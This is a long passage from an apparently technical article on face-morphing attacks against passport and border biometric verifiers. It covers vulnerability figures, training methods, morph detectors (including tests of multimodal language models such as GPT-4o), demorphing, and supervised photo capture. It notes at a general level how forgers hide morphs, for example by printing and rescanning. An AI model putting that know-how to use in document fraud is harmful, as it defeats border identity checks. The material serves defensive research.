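| Verifier, November 2022 | Morphs accepted as both people | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| cybercore-002 | 24% | under 1% |
| tinkoff-001 | 11% | 2.4% |
| A generic verifier | 39% | 1.2% |
| A "morph resistant" verifier | 4.8% | 11.2% |

The first verifier accepted one in 10,000 strangers, but it matched almost one in four morphs (photographs that blend two people's faces) to both contributors. The morph-resistant verifier did much better on morphs but would have turned away one in nine honest travellers, which few airports could tolerate.

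There has been little progress since. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a May 2026 presentation by Mei Ngan, who works on the evaluation. She showed results for five leading developers: Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Over seven years their verifiers' error rates on ordinary photographs fell markedly, but their vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all. NIST hopes that work on telling twins apart may also solve the problem with morphs. Both tasks require a verifier to reject a face that is very close to the right one.

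### Are better verifiers more vulnerable?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that improving a verifier makes it accept more morphs. Ibsen and colleagues call this the "morphing attack paradox". In 2020 Ngan said that "the more accurate the algorithm, the more vulnerable it is to morphing attacks", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials trustworthiness a growing problem*. NIST had found that the verifiers most likely to reject morphs were also the most likely to reject genuine pairs.

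In a 2020 study, Sarkar and colleagues reached the same conclusion using three deep networks. The table shows the accuracy they cite for each network on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of everyday photographs, and the percentage of one kind of landmark morph that each accepted at a false match rate of 0.1%. The last three columns give this percentage for morphs made from three photograph collections. The bottom row is a baseline that uses Gabor filters, an older technique, instead of a deep network.

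| Verifier | Accuracy on LFW | FRLL morphs | FERET morphs | FRGC morphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 83.3% | 41.1% | 6.9% |
| ArcFace | 99.53% | 59.8% | 34.6% | 11.9% |
| VGG-Face | 98.95% | 39.7% | 22.0% | 5.5% |
| Gabor filters | not given | 87.2% | 66.6% | 7.1% |

FaceNet, the most accurate of the three networks, accepted more morphs than VGG-Face, the least accurate, in all three collections. But ArcFace accepted more than FaceNet on FRGC, and the Gabor baseline accepted more than all three networks on FRLL and FERET. Three networks are a small sample, and FaceNet and ArcFace differ in accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The 2022 follow-up by Sarkar and colleagues repeats the claim, but it uses the same three networks and many of the same results, so it adds little independent support. One of NIST's four examples is also an exception, since cybercore-002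 rejected fewer genuine pairs than the generic verifier and also accepted fewer morphs.

The choice of photographs affected the rate more than the choice of network did. FaceNet's rate was 83% on FRLL and 7% on FRGC. Ibsen and colleagues point out that the FRLL pictures of each person come from a single session and differ only slightly in expression, which makes them easier to match than a passport photograph and a picture taken years later.

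Marriott, Romdhani and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks*, tested the claim directly by comparing a verifier from 2017 with one from 2019. Three of the four researchers work for IDEMIA, which sells face recognition and so has an interest in the result. For each of 5,478 people in LFW, the team picked fifty other people at random, chose the most similar as the accomplice, and made morphs with an image generator.

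| | Older verifier | Newer verifier, same false match rate | Newer verifier, same false rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False match rate | 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.00018% |
| False rejection rate | 0.73% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| Morphs accepted as both people | 1.99% | 2.96% | 0.07% |

At the same false match rate, the newer verifier accepted about 50% more morphs than the older one. With a stricter threshold, at which it rejected as many genuine pairs as the older verifier, the newer one accepted almost none of the same morphs.

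In an invented example of how this happens, a typical morph has a weaker similarity of 0.45 in the older verifier and 0.38 in the newer one, so the newer verifier is better at recognising that the morph is someone else. But it has also become much better at telling strangers apart, and their scores have fallen further than the morph's, so the threshold that lets through one stranger in 100,000 drops from 0.50 to 0.35. The older verifier rejects the morph, since 0.45 is below 0.50, and the newer one accepts it, since 0.38 is above 0.35. If the newer verifier could instead use a threshold of 0.48 without rejecting more genuine pairs than the older one did, it would reject the morph by a wide margin.

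A better verifier lets its operator either turn away fewer honest travellers or accept fewer morphs. Operating rules lead to fewer honest travellers being turned away, because they fix the false match rate. Frontex, the EU's border agency, recommends a rate of 0.1%, and Apila cites a target for the EU's new Entry/Exit System of less than 1% false rejections at a false match rate of 0.05%. NIST also fixes the false match rate. When that rate is fixed, a verifier that is better at telling strangers apart gets a lower threshold, which morphs pass more easily. The paradox therefore results partly from how operators and evaluators set thresholds, which is why Marriott and colleagues recommend that operators test morphs before choosing a threshold.

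Figures from Ibsen and colleagues show that a stricter threshold also helps against landmark morphs. For an unmodified ArcFace verifier, reducing the false match rate from 0.1% to 0.001% cut the combined rate of accepted morphs and rejected genuine pairs from 76% to 28%, while the rate of rejected genuine pairs stayed near 0%. That is still far above the 0.07% in the IDEMIA study, but the generator morphs in that study were already weak, since even the older verifier accepted only 2% of them, and they came from everyday photographs. A stricter threshold is unlikely to stop all high-quality morphs made from passport-style portraits.

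### Training a verifier to push morphs away

A verifier normally learns to place photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. One training method, triplet loss, compares an "anchor" photograph with a second photograph of the same person and one of a stranger. The loss penalises the network unless the stranger's photograph is farther from the anchor than the second photograph by some margin. This training includes no morphs, so it doesn't teach the network to place them away from their contributors.

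TetraLoss, the method of Ibsen and colleagues, adds a morph of the anchor person with someone else. For each group of four images, the loss is

max{ d(anchor, same person) + margin − min[ d(anchor, stranger), d(anchor, morph) ], 0 }

where d is the distance between embeddings. The minimum selects whichever of the stranger and the morph is closer to the anchor. If the stranger is 1.4 away and the morph is 0.8 away, only the morph counts, and training pushes it outwards until it is as far away as the stranger. The method doesn't retrain the original verifier. A small network of four layers takes the verifier's existing embeddings and produces new ones.

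Ibsen and colleagues trained on morphs from one photograph collection and tested on another, using different morphing tools. Their error measure is the share of morph attacks accepted plus the share of genuine pairs rejected. The table shows the results for ArcFace.

| False match rate | Original: sum | TetraLoss: morph attacks accepted | TetraLoss: genuine pairs rejected | TetraLoss: sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
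| 0.1% | 76% | 27% | 1% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 58% | 14% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.001% | 28% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

At the false match rate that Frontex recommends, TetraLoss cut the sum by almost two thirds while rejecting about 1% of genuine pairs. At the strictest setting, it rejected one genuine pair in ten. With a smaller version of ArcFace, it rejected 29% at that setting, and the sum was 32%, worse than the original's 25%.

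The original verifier also reached 28% morph acceptance with the strictest threshold, while rejecting almost no genuine pairs. These results therefore show no clear advantage for TetraLoss over a stricter threshold when both reject a similar share of genuine pairs. TetraLoss training is more useful to an operator who has to keep the false match rate at 0.1%, or who will accept rejecting a few per cent of genuine pairs to lower morph acceptance further.

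Adding the two error rates can also mislead, and Marriott and colleagues object that it gives them equal weight. Ibsen and colleagues trained a verifier with ordinary triplet loss, using a morph in place of the stranger. At a false match rate of 0.1%, it accepted only 8% of morph attacks, but it rejected 17% of genuine pairs because the training no longer included complete strangers. Its sum of 25% looks better than TetraLoss's 28%, but TetraLoss stayed usable because its training included strangers as well as morphs.

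Medvedev and Gonçalves use a similar idea in their quadruplet loss. Let a be the anchor, p another photograph of the same person, n a photograph of a second person, and m a morph of the two people. Training aims for

d²(a, p) + α < ¼ [ d²(a, n) + d²(a, m) + d²(n, m) + d²(p, m) ]

where α is the margin. The right-hand side is an average, so a large distance to the second person can compensate for a small distance to the morph. With unit embeddings at right angles and the morph exactly at their midpoint, it is already about 0.94. The condition can then hold for a modest margin even though the morph hasn't moved, which TetraLoss's minimum makes harder.

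The researchers compared this with ordinary triplet loss on two types of morph, using 2,142 of each. They set each verifier's threshold so that it rejected 1% of genuine pairs. The figures are ProdAvg rates, the version that multiplies the two contributors' acceptance rates.

| Training | Landmark morphs | Generator morphs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Triplet loss | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Quadruplet loss | 93.5% | 64.2% |
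| Quadruplet loss with self-morphs | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The improvement was small for landmark morphs and considerable for generator morphs. Under the more lenient MinMax version, which counts only the best picture of each person, the quadruplet verifier still accepted 99.8% of landmark morphs and 91.9% of generator morphs. It is unclear whether the verifier became less accurate on ordinary photographs. False rejections were fixed at 1%, so any loss of accuracy would appear in the false match rate, which the results don't include.

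The last row involves self-morphs, which blend two photographs of the same person and count as genuine in training, so that the network learns that blending traces alone don't make a face a different person. Medvedev and Gonçalves conclude that self-morphs had no significant effect, but adding them removed almost all of the improvement over triplet loss. One explanation is that the quadruplet verifier had partly learned to recognise blending traces instead of the mixture of identities, a shortcut that would fail against cleaner morphs.

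### Thresholds set with synthetic faces

An operator needs suitable photographs to set the threshold, but privacy law often limits access to real ones. Apila tested whether synthetic faces could replace them. He found the threshold at which EdgeFace, a small verifier, reached each target false match rate on each of two synthetic collections, FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE. He then applied those thresholds to real photographs and to 2,175 landmark morphs. The genuine pairs in this table come from Color FERET, the collection of real photographs taken under controlled conditions.

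| Collection used to set the threshold | Target false match rate | Threshold | Morphs accepted as both people | Genuine pairs rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.1% | 0.492 | 73.4% | 0.00% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.05% | 0.518 | 63.4% | 0.00% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.01% | 0.570 | 40.8% | 0.03% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.1% | 0.640 | 13.6% | 0.33% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.05% | 0.663 | 7.6% | 0.66% |
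| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.01% | 0.708 | 1.8% | 1.97% |

Two operators using the same verifier and the same target false match rate of 0.05% could differ eightfold in how many morphs they accept, solely because they used different synthetic faces to set their thresholds. On Color FERET, one of the looser thresholds, set with FLUXSyn-ID for that target, accepted only about 0.0005% of strangers, a hundredth of the target rate, but still accepted 63% of morphs as both people.

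The Syn-Multi-PIE thresholds look far better in this table, but they depend on controlled photographs. The same three thresholds rejected 28%, 35% and 49% of genuine pairs in the second real collection, which has more varied expressions and lighting. Apila therefore recommends using synthetic faces only for a first estimate, then testing on real photographs from the intended setting and on morphs.

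The study reports that only 2.5% of morphs passed as both people at the strictest FLUXSyn-ID threshold, 0.630, but that 13.6% passed at the higher Syn-Multi-PIE threshold, 0.640. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because raising the threshold can't increase the number accepted when the verifier and the morphs are the same. The 2.5% doesn't fit the other results, which fall steadily as the threshold rises.

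## Detecting and preventing morphed face photographs

A passport office or border agency can't rely on its verifier to reject morphs, because a morph can closely resemble both contributors. The agency can test photographs for signs of morphing or take the photographs itself.

A single-image detector examines only the suspect photograph, which is often all a passport office has when someone applies by post or online. A differential detector compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as a live picture taken at a border gate.

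### Looking for traces of blending

A morphing program has to align two faces whose features don't match exactly. According to Ngan and Grother, the mismatch tends to show around the irises, nostrils, lips and eyebrows, and in patches of skin with inconsistent texture or colour. Averaging also leaves traces too fine for a person to notice. If two photographs contain independent random noise of equal strength, an equal blend of them has half the noise variance, so a blended cheek can be smoother than it should be. According to *StableMorph*, detectors look for such traces in texture, image degradation, distorted corners and edges, and the features that deep networks compute.

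Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, describes a recent single-image detector that works as follows:

1. It converts the photograph to greyscale, smooths it slightly and computes the Laplacian at each pixel, which measures how far the brightness departs from a steady gradient. Along a single row of pixels, this is the left neighbour plus the right neighbour minus twice the pixel itself. Brightnesses of 100, 110 and 120 give 0, while 100, 100 and 150 give 50.
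2. It drops the signs and rescales the results to run from 0 to 1. On the resulting map, edges and fine texture stand out and smooth shading disappears.
3. It cuts the map into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes the mean, the variance and the average squared value of each square.
4. The image-and-text model CLIP computes an embedding for each square of the photograph. CLIP's own weights stay fixed, but small added layers adjust its processing, and the statistics from step 3 control how strongly they do so.
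5. The detector combines the squares into one embedding, using learned weights so that a few suspicious squares can count for more than the rest, and computes a probability that the photograph is a morph.

The map from step 2 shows every eyelash and wrinkle along with any trace of morphing, so the classifier has to learn which patterns ordinary faces produce. The rescaling depends on the map's most extreme pixel, so one very sharp edge, such as a spectacle frame, lowers the values everywhere else. Ramachandra tested the detector on four photograph collections and seven morphing methods, and reports that it beat nine recent single-image detectors.

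A careful forger can remove many of these traces. Ngan and Grother note that touching up a morph, or printing and rescanning it, can partly or completely remove visible flaws. Verifiers accept printed and scanned morphs about as often as digital ones, so printing and rescanning can hide a morph from a detector without making it less useful to the forger.

### Comparing the photograph with the traveller

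A differential detector usually computes the same kind of embeddings as a verifier, one for the document photograph and one for the live picture, and subtracts them. A small classifier trained on genuine and morphed pairs then scores the difference. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (Ramachandra and Li, 2026) describes this as the conventional design, along with simpler versions that use the similarity between the two embeddings directly.

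Subtracting keeps information that a similarity score throws away. Let d and a be the embeddings of the document photograph and the live picture, both of length 1. Then

‖d − a‖² = 2 − 2(d · a)

The length of the difference therefore contains the same information as the similarity, but its direction adds information. Suppose a ten-year-old photograph of the traveller and a fresh morph both have a similarity of 0.7 to the live picture. A verifier can't separate them. But the difference for the old photograph may point in a direction typical of ageing, while the difference for the morph points partly towards someone else's face. A classifier that has learned which directions are common among genuine pairs has some chance of telling them apart.

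DifFoundMAD, a 2026 method, takes these differences from DINO, a general image model, and trains only a small component on top of it. Ramachandra and Li point out that the method still needs labelled morphs for training.

Since 2019, NIST has tested both types of detector on photographs it keeps secret so that developers can't train on them. Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors work well on morphs from a program represented in their training data, but are often very poor on morphs from other programs. Differential detectors are more consistent across programs because they rely mostly on whose face is in the picture and less on the traces a particular program leaves. *MADPromptS* (2025) also describes them as generally more accurate because they have a second picture for comparison.

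Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts* reports that, at a false alarm rate of 1%, single-image detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from familiar software but under 40% from unfamiliar software. Differential detectors caught between 72% and 90%.

NIST's public results table lists each detector's miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.003, or three in 1,000 genuine photographs. This standard is stricter than 1% and requires a higher threshold, so in NIST's table the same detectors could detect no more of the same morphs than the rates above.

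How much a detector's miss rate rises at a stricter threshold can vary with the type of morph. *Fused Classification For Differential Face Morphing Detection* (2023) reports that when an older differential detector's false alarm rate fell from 10% to 1%, its miss rate rose from 6% to 32% for morphs made with the program FaceMorpher, and from 50% to 96% for morphs made with the image generator StyleGAN. Some of the missed StyleGAN morphs may be harmless, because the miss rate includes morphs that a verifier would reject, and verifiers reject many StyleGAN morphs. A missed morph gets someone across a border only if the verifier also accepts it.

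### What a 72% detection rate means at a border

In her May 2026 presentation, Ngan said the best detectors were very close to being useful in practice. According to Biometric Update, her example was a leading differential detector that catches about 72% of morphs while falsely flagging one in 100 genuine photographs.

Suppose a million travellers pass through gates with this detector, and 100 of them carry a passport with a morphed photograph.

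| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passport with a morph | 72 | 28 | 100 |
| Passport with a genuine photograph | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,071 | 989,929 | 1,000,000 |

Only 72 of the 10,071 alarms are real, or about one in 140. An alarm still raises the probability of a morph about 72-fold, but that probability starts at one in 10,000. For half of the alarms to be real, about one traveller in 73 would have to carry a morph.

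At NIST's stricter false alarm rate of 0.003, the detector would raise about 3,000 false alarms. Even if it still caught all 72 morphs, which is optimistic, only 2.3% of its alarms would be correct.

A second check helps much more if it makes different mistakes. If an independent test with the same error rates examined everyone who set off the first alarm, it would flag about 52 of the morphs and 100 honest travellers, so about a third of the remaining alarms would be real. Running the same software on another live picture wouldn't achieve this, because a traveller whose face has changed a lot since the passport photograph will probably set off the alarm twice.

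Ngan suggested running detectors behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards. An agency could learn how common morphs are from these investigations, but not from the number of alarms alone. The 100 morphs add only about 71 alarms to the 10,000 that would occur without them, and the number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 in either direction by chance.

Immediate alarms would add delay at a gate that already turns some honest people away. Ngan and Grother suggest two ways to limit this delay. An agency could make the verifier slightly less strict, which would let through a few more impostors, or it could skip morph detection for passports from countries that take the photograph under supervision. If 60% of the million travellers had such passports, false alarms would fall from about 10,000 to about 4,000.

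### Training detectors without morphs

Single-image detectors fail on unfamiliar morphs partly because they learn from a small number of morphing programs. One example is the detector in *MADation* (Caldeira, Ozgur and colleagues, 2025), which the paper presents as the first adaptation of a large general-purpose image model to this task. *SRL-MAD* (Paulo, Proença and Neves, 2026) compares it with other detectors after training on morphs made with one program, OpenCV. MADation's equal error rate was 1.5% on OpenCV morphs of faces from the FRLL collection and 27.9% on AMSL morphs, another type of landmark morph made from the same collection.

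*Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) tests this more directly. The researchers repeatedly trained a detector on all but one type of morph, then tested it on the type left out. Morphs from a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, were very hard to detect unless the training data included them.

Developers can add each new type of morph to the training data, but a network that keeps learning from new data tends to lose what it learned before, and the data will always lag behind the newest morphing program. Some researchers therefore train detectors on imitations of the traces that morphing leaves.

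*Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2022) trained a deepfake detector using fakes made by blending two slightly altered copies of the same photograph. Since both copies show the same person, the blending traces are the main difference between the real and fake training images. The training images also don't include the output of any particular deepfake program.

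SelfMAD (2025) applies the approach to morphs. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reports that Marija Ivanovska of the University of Ljubljana described the method at the May 2026 workshop. Her team takes genuine photographs, adds the kinds of traces that morphs leave, and trains the detector to find those traces, without making any morphs. Paulo and colleagues explain that the simulated traces include changes to pixels and to the image's frequencies (how strongly coarse and fine patterns appear). A successor, SelfMAD++, adds a general-purpose image model and examines local details more closely.

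The self-morphs used to train some verifiers and differential detectors look similar, but researchers label them genuine. This makes sense for a system that can compare two pictures, whereas a single-image detector can use only the traces left by morphing.

One-class training uses no fakes, real or simulated. The detector learns what genuine photographs look like and flags anything that deviates. *Unsupervised Face Morphing Attack Detection via Self-paced Anomaly Detection* (Fang, Boutros and Damer, 2022) describes SPL-MAD, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The error in the rebuilt image is the score. Paulo and colleagues note that morphs can be easier to rebuild than genuine photographs, which may be because blending has already removed some of their detail.

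SRL-MAD, the method of Paulo and colleagues, looks at frequencies instead. A Fourier transform describes the photograph as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. In ordinary photographs the strength S of these patterns falls steadily as their frequency f rises, roughly along a line

log S(f) ≈ a + b log f

The method fits this line to each photograph and subtracts it, leaving only the departures from the usual decline. It uses learned weights to reduce these departures to three numbers, one each for low, middle and high frequencies. An autoencoder then compresses the three numbers into one. If that number is far from the values that genuine photographs produce, the photograph is suspect.

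The table shows the equal error rates, in per cent, that Paulo and colleagues report. FERET and FRLL are the photograph collections the faces came from.

| Morphs | SPL-MAD | SRL-MAD | SelfMAD++ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FERET, FaceMorpher | 20.4 | 16.5 | 0.4 |
| FERET, OpenCV | 25.7 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| FERET, StyleGAN 2 | 25.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| FRLL, AMSL | 3.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| FRLL, FaceMorpher | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
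| FRLL, OpenCV | 1.9 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| FRLL, StyleGAN 2 | 14.7 | 13.0 | 1.5 |
| FRLL, WebMorph | 6.4 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| FRLL, diffusion (MorDIFF) | 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SRL-MAD averages 4.8% and SelfMAD++ about 1%, so on these tests simulated traces worked better than no fakes. (The paper's printed averages for SPL-MAD and SelfMAD++ are slightly higher than those calculated from its rows, but the order is the same.) SRL-MAD and SelfMAD++ both separated the diffusion morphs perfectly, so the difficulty of diffusion morphs in the 2023 test may have come more from how that detector was trained than from the morphs.

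A detector's error rate depends on the source photographs as much as on the morphing program. On FaceMorpher morphs, SRL-MAD had an error rate of 0.1% for FRLL faces and 16.5% for FERET faces. To catch 95% of the FERET morphs, it would have to flag 38% of the genuine photographs. One-class detectors are especially prone to this problem because an unfamiliar camera or scanner can also make a genuine photograph look abnormal.

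The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look. FRLL contains only 204 genuine test photographs, according to *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack Detection* (Otroshi Shahreza, Khan and colleagues, 2026). A single false alarm would give a rate of 0.5%, so the collection is too small to show whether a detector could meet NIST's limit of 0.3%.

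### Asking a multimodal language model

General-purpose models that accept both images and text may be able to detect morphs without special training. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues gave 16 such models, all with openly available weights, one photograph at a time and prompted them to score it from 0 (definitely a morph) to 1 (definitely genuine). They measured error as the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, InternVL3-8B, averaged 19.4% over four photograph collections, with 11% on one and 30% on another. Several other models were close to 50%.

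Part of the problem was asking the model to write a number. An existing method instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and it reduced InternVL3-8B's error to about 13%. These probabilities thus contained more information about morphing than the written scores.

Ramachandra and Li tried differential detection with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They gave it a trusted picture and a document photograph and asked whether the document photograph was a morph. They used photographs of ten people to choose the best of 50 generated prompts, then compared it with a hand-written prompt on photographs of 40 other people. GPT-4o judged each pair three times, and a single positive answer counted as an alarm. The table shows how many of the 40 morphs of each type it missed.

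| Morphs | Hand-written prompt | Selected prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Landmark | 34 | 23 |
| MIPGAN-2 (image generator) | 18 | 0 |
| PIPE (diffusion) | 32 | 0 |
| All 120 morphs | 84 (70%) | 23 (19%) |

Changing the wording of the prompt greatly changed GPT-4o's results on the same pictures. With the selected prompt, it missed only landmark morphs, the oldest type. It found no visible blending in one of them and gave it a risk score of 5 out of 100, the same score it gave a genuine pair. With another prompt, it described differences in the eyes and nose of a landmark morph but still rated the risk at 5, lower than the 10 it gave a genuine pair.

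Both these prompts told GPT-4o to focus on blending traces and skin texture. This may have led it to act as a single-image detector even though it also had a trusted picture. Ramachandra and Li didn't repeat the test without the trusted picture, so it is unclear how much GPT-4o used it.

The 40 genuine pairs produced no false alarms, but a detector with a true false alarm rate of 7% would still have about a one in 20 chance of the same result. At a border, 7% would mean 70,000 false alarms per million travellers. A much simpler method, an ordinary image network with a fixed limit on the distance between the two embeddings, came close to the selected prompt. It missed 25% of the morphs and raised no false alarms. Newer language models may do better than GPT-4o, but only a far larger test could show that they are ready for border use.

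### Recovering the other face

Demorphing uses a live picture of the traveller to estimate and remove that person's contribution to the photograph. It then checks whether the remaining face belongs to someone else.

In the simplest version, the document photograph D is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the live face L, with weight w, and an unknown face X:

D = wL + (1 − w)X

Solving for the unknown face gives

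X = (D − wL) / (1 − w)

For an equal blend, X = 2D − L, where D is the document photograph, L is the live picture and X is the unknown face. If a pixel has a brightness of 130 in the document and 100 in the live picture, its brightness in the unknown face was 160. If the document photograph is genuine and identical to the live picture, D = L, so X = L and the formula gives the traveller's own face.

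Real pairs are never identical, and subtracting L from both sides of the solution shows why this causes trouble:

X − L = (D − L) / (1 − w)

With w = ½, demorphing doubles every difference between the two pictures, including those caused by ageing, a new beard or harsher light. At w = 0.7, it more than triples them. Ramachandra and Li also note that the results can depend on assumptions about the blending process and on image quality.

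Newer methods train a network to reconstruct the missing face instead of subtracting pixels. Biometric Update describes one, SFDemorpher, which Raul Ismayilov of the University of Twente and his colleagues trained on real and synthetic data. NIST's evaluation now includes a demorphing track, which tests how well software recovers the original faces from a morph. A recovered face would be more useful to an investigator than a score, since it might help identify the accomplice.

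### Searching a database and using video

A passport office that keeps earlier applicants' photographs can compare each new photograph with all of them. When an honest person renews a passport, Ngan and Grother expect that person's earlier photographs to rank first, with very high similarities. If the new photograph is a morph, one or both contributors should rank first, with similarities that are high but lower than usual. An honest first-time applicant should have no strong match, whereas a morph may match a contributor who is already in the database.

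With photographs taken under controlled conditions, a halfway morph of two unrelated people might have a similarity of about 0.62 to earlier photographs of each contributor. A genuine photograph would not usually be that similar to photographs of two different people, unless they were relatives who look alike.

The method needs a much stricter threshold than a one-to-one comparison does. A verifier that accepts one stranger in 10,000 would return about 1,000 strangers from a database of ten million photographs. The method also fails if neither contributor is in the database, for instance if both hold foreign passports. But many passport offices already have the search software, so the method is easy to try. Ngan said in May 2026 that early results for renewals were encouraging.

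Video can improve the comparison at the gate. Some automated gates already record a short clip of the traveller, and a video-based detector can ignore or give less weight to frames that are blurred or badly lit. The extra frames don't help with ageing, because the traveller is the same age in all of them. A contest at a 2026 biometrics conference attracted 24 valid entries. Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna called the results promising but said the field needs more large datasets.

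### How well people spot morphs

Most people can recognise a friend in very different photographs, but they are surprisingly bad at judging whether a stranger is the person in a passport photograph. NIST's guide illustrates this with two morphs: one of famous people, which a reader immediately sees is a morph, and one of strangers, which looks like an ordinary photograph of another stranger.

At the May 2026 workshop, David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde reported that untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends as a match for the fraudster. Explaining morphs to people improved this by only 10%. Other studies found that people who check faces for a living did no better than the public. Robertson recommends choosing border staff for their natural ability instead, since a few people, known as super-recognisers, are exceptionally good with unfamiliar faces.

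Border guards sometimes catch morphed passports that automated gates miss. In the Slovenian cases, travellers paid between €15,000 and €30,000 for a morphed passport, and several passengers on one flight had passed through automated gates with them. Biometric Update reported from a 2022 conference that an alert Polish border guard caught one of these passengers.

Officers can also miss a morph after the detector has flagged it. If officers in the example above checked all 10,071 alarms only by comparing faces, and did no better than Robertson's untrained observers, they would accept as genuine about 48 of the 72 morphs that the detector had caught. Officers who know that an alarm has sounded may be more suspicious than volunteers in a study, but with 139 false alarms for every real one, they would soon learn to expect a false alarm.

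Ngan and Grother therefore recommend collecting other evidence after a differential detector flags a traveller. Officers should look for blending flaws and for permanent features that appear in only one picture, such as a scar, a mole or the shape of an ear. They should also run a single-image detector, if they have one, and take a new high-quality picture of the traveller.

The new picture (Y) can be compared with the document photograph (M) and the gate picture (X). For an honest traveller, X and Y should be the most similar pair because they date from the same day, and M should match Y better than it matches X because Y is of high quality. If M and Y are much less similar than photographs of one person normally are, and the passport is fairly recent, ageing is a poor explanation and a morph becomes more likely.

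Some passports also contain fingerprints or iris images. Officials usually collect these in person, so an applicant has much less opportunity to manipulate them. A morphed photograph doesn't help a traveller whose fingerprints don't match.

A passport office has no traveller to examine, but it may have the photograph's digital file and earlier photographs of the applicant. The file can include the date, the place, the camera and sometimes the editing software, although a careful forger will remove or change these details. For a renewal, the office can compare the new photograph with every earlier one. If doubts remain, Ngan and Grother advise rejecting the application, keeping the photograph as evidence, and asking the applicant to have a new picture taken at a trusted site.

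### Taking the photograph under supervision

An applicant can submit a morph only if the passport office accepts photographs from applicants. If an official takes the picture during an appointment and sends it straight to the passport system, the applicant never handles the file. This practice, called live enrolment, works equally well against new morphing programs because it doesn't depend on finding traces of morphing. In 2020, Biometric Update described it as the only sure way to prevent manipulated photographs.

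The main drawback is travel, which can be considerable for people who live far from an office. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising trained and vetted photographers at places such as town halls and post offices to take pictures and send them directly and securely to the passport authority.

Unattended equipment is cheaper but less trustworthy. A photo booth can encrypt its pictures and block uploads, but someone could still hold a tablet showing a morph in front of the camera, so the booth needs software to distinguish a live face from a displayed one. A phone app needs this too, along with protection against software that feeds it a false camera image.

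Detection and supervised capture can also work together. Ngan and Grother describe an office that accepts remote applications but asks anyone whose photograph sets off an alarm to come in. A false alarm then means a trip for an honest applicant, which is much less serious than a refusal at the border, so the office can use a lower threshold. With a false alarm rate of 5%, 95% of honest applicants could still apply from home.

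Supervised capture doesn't remove morphs from passports already issued. If a country issues ten-year passports at a steady rate and switches to supervised capture today, about half of its valid passports will still have unsupervised photographs in five years. A gate that skips morph detection for that country's passports would also need to check the date of issue. Ngan and Grother don't name the countries that require supervised capture, so a border agency would have to compile its own list, with the date each one switched.

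## Photographs with one generated region

In inpainting, a user marks an area of a photograph, called the mask, and types a short description, and a generative model fills the area in. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) separates two cases. A tool can paste the generated region into the original photograph, which produces a splice, or it can regenerate the whole picture, as many tools do, so that every pixel is new. People rarely see the difference, but whether a given detector catches the edit depends largely on which method the tool used.

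### Why an edit changes the whole picture

Most current inpainting models work on a compressed version of the photograph. An encoder turns the photograph into a smaller grid of numbers, the model generates the new content within that grid, and a decoder turns the whole grid back into pixels. The encoder and decoder together form an autoencoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the grid is one eighth of the photograph's width and height and holds four numbers per cell, so a colour photograph of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

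Something has to get lost, and Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, explain what. They describe a photograph x as a meaningful signal plus random noise from the camera's sensor. The compressed version z has room for the signal but hardly any for the noise. A decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by returning the average of all the photographs that z could stand for, written E[x | z]. The variance of the photographs splits into two parts:

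Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The decoder's output contains only the variation in the first part, so the noise disappears. Take a plain wall with a brightness of 100 and a sensor noise variance of 9. If z records only "wall, brightness 100", the best reconstruction is 100 everywhere, which has a variance of 0. This is an approximation, because real decoders are also trained on other objectives and can add texture. But when the researchers passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder without edits, the errors were largest where the photographs had the most fine detail.

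In a typical edit, 43% of the total change in pixel values lies outside the mask. The autoencoder accounts for 97% of the change in the background's frequency spectrum, and the generative model adds less than 2%. A detector can therefore learn a shortcut, as with the metal token on the hospital X-rays, and flag edited photographs by the autoencoder's trace across the whole picture without recognising the generated region.

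### Putting the original background back

Nebioglu and colleagues tested how much detectors depend on this trace by comparing standard edits with versions in which everything outside the mask is restored to the original. They call this comparison Inpainting Exchange. The generated region is the same in both versions, so a detector that recognises generated content should flag both.

Their benchmark has 30,000 matched triplets, each with a real photograph, a standard edit and the exchanged version. The photographs show faces, street scenes, rooms and everyday subjects. Three models made the edits, and the median edit covers about 4% of the picture. The researchers saved all three versions as JPEG files in the same way, so a classifier can't use the file format to tell them apart.

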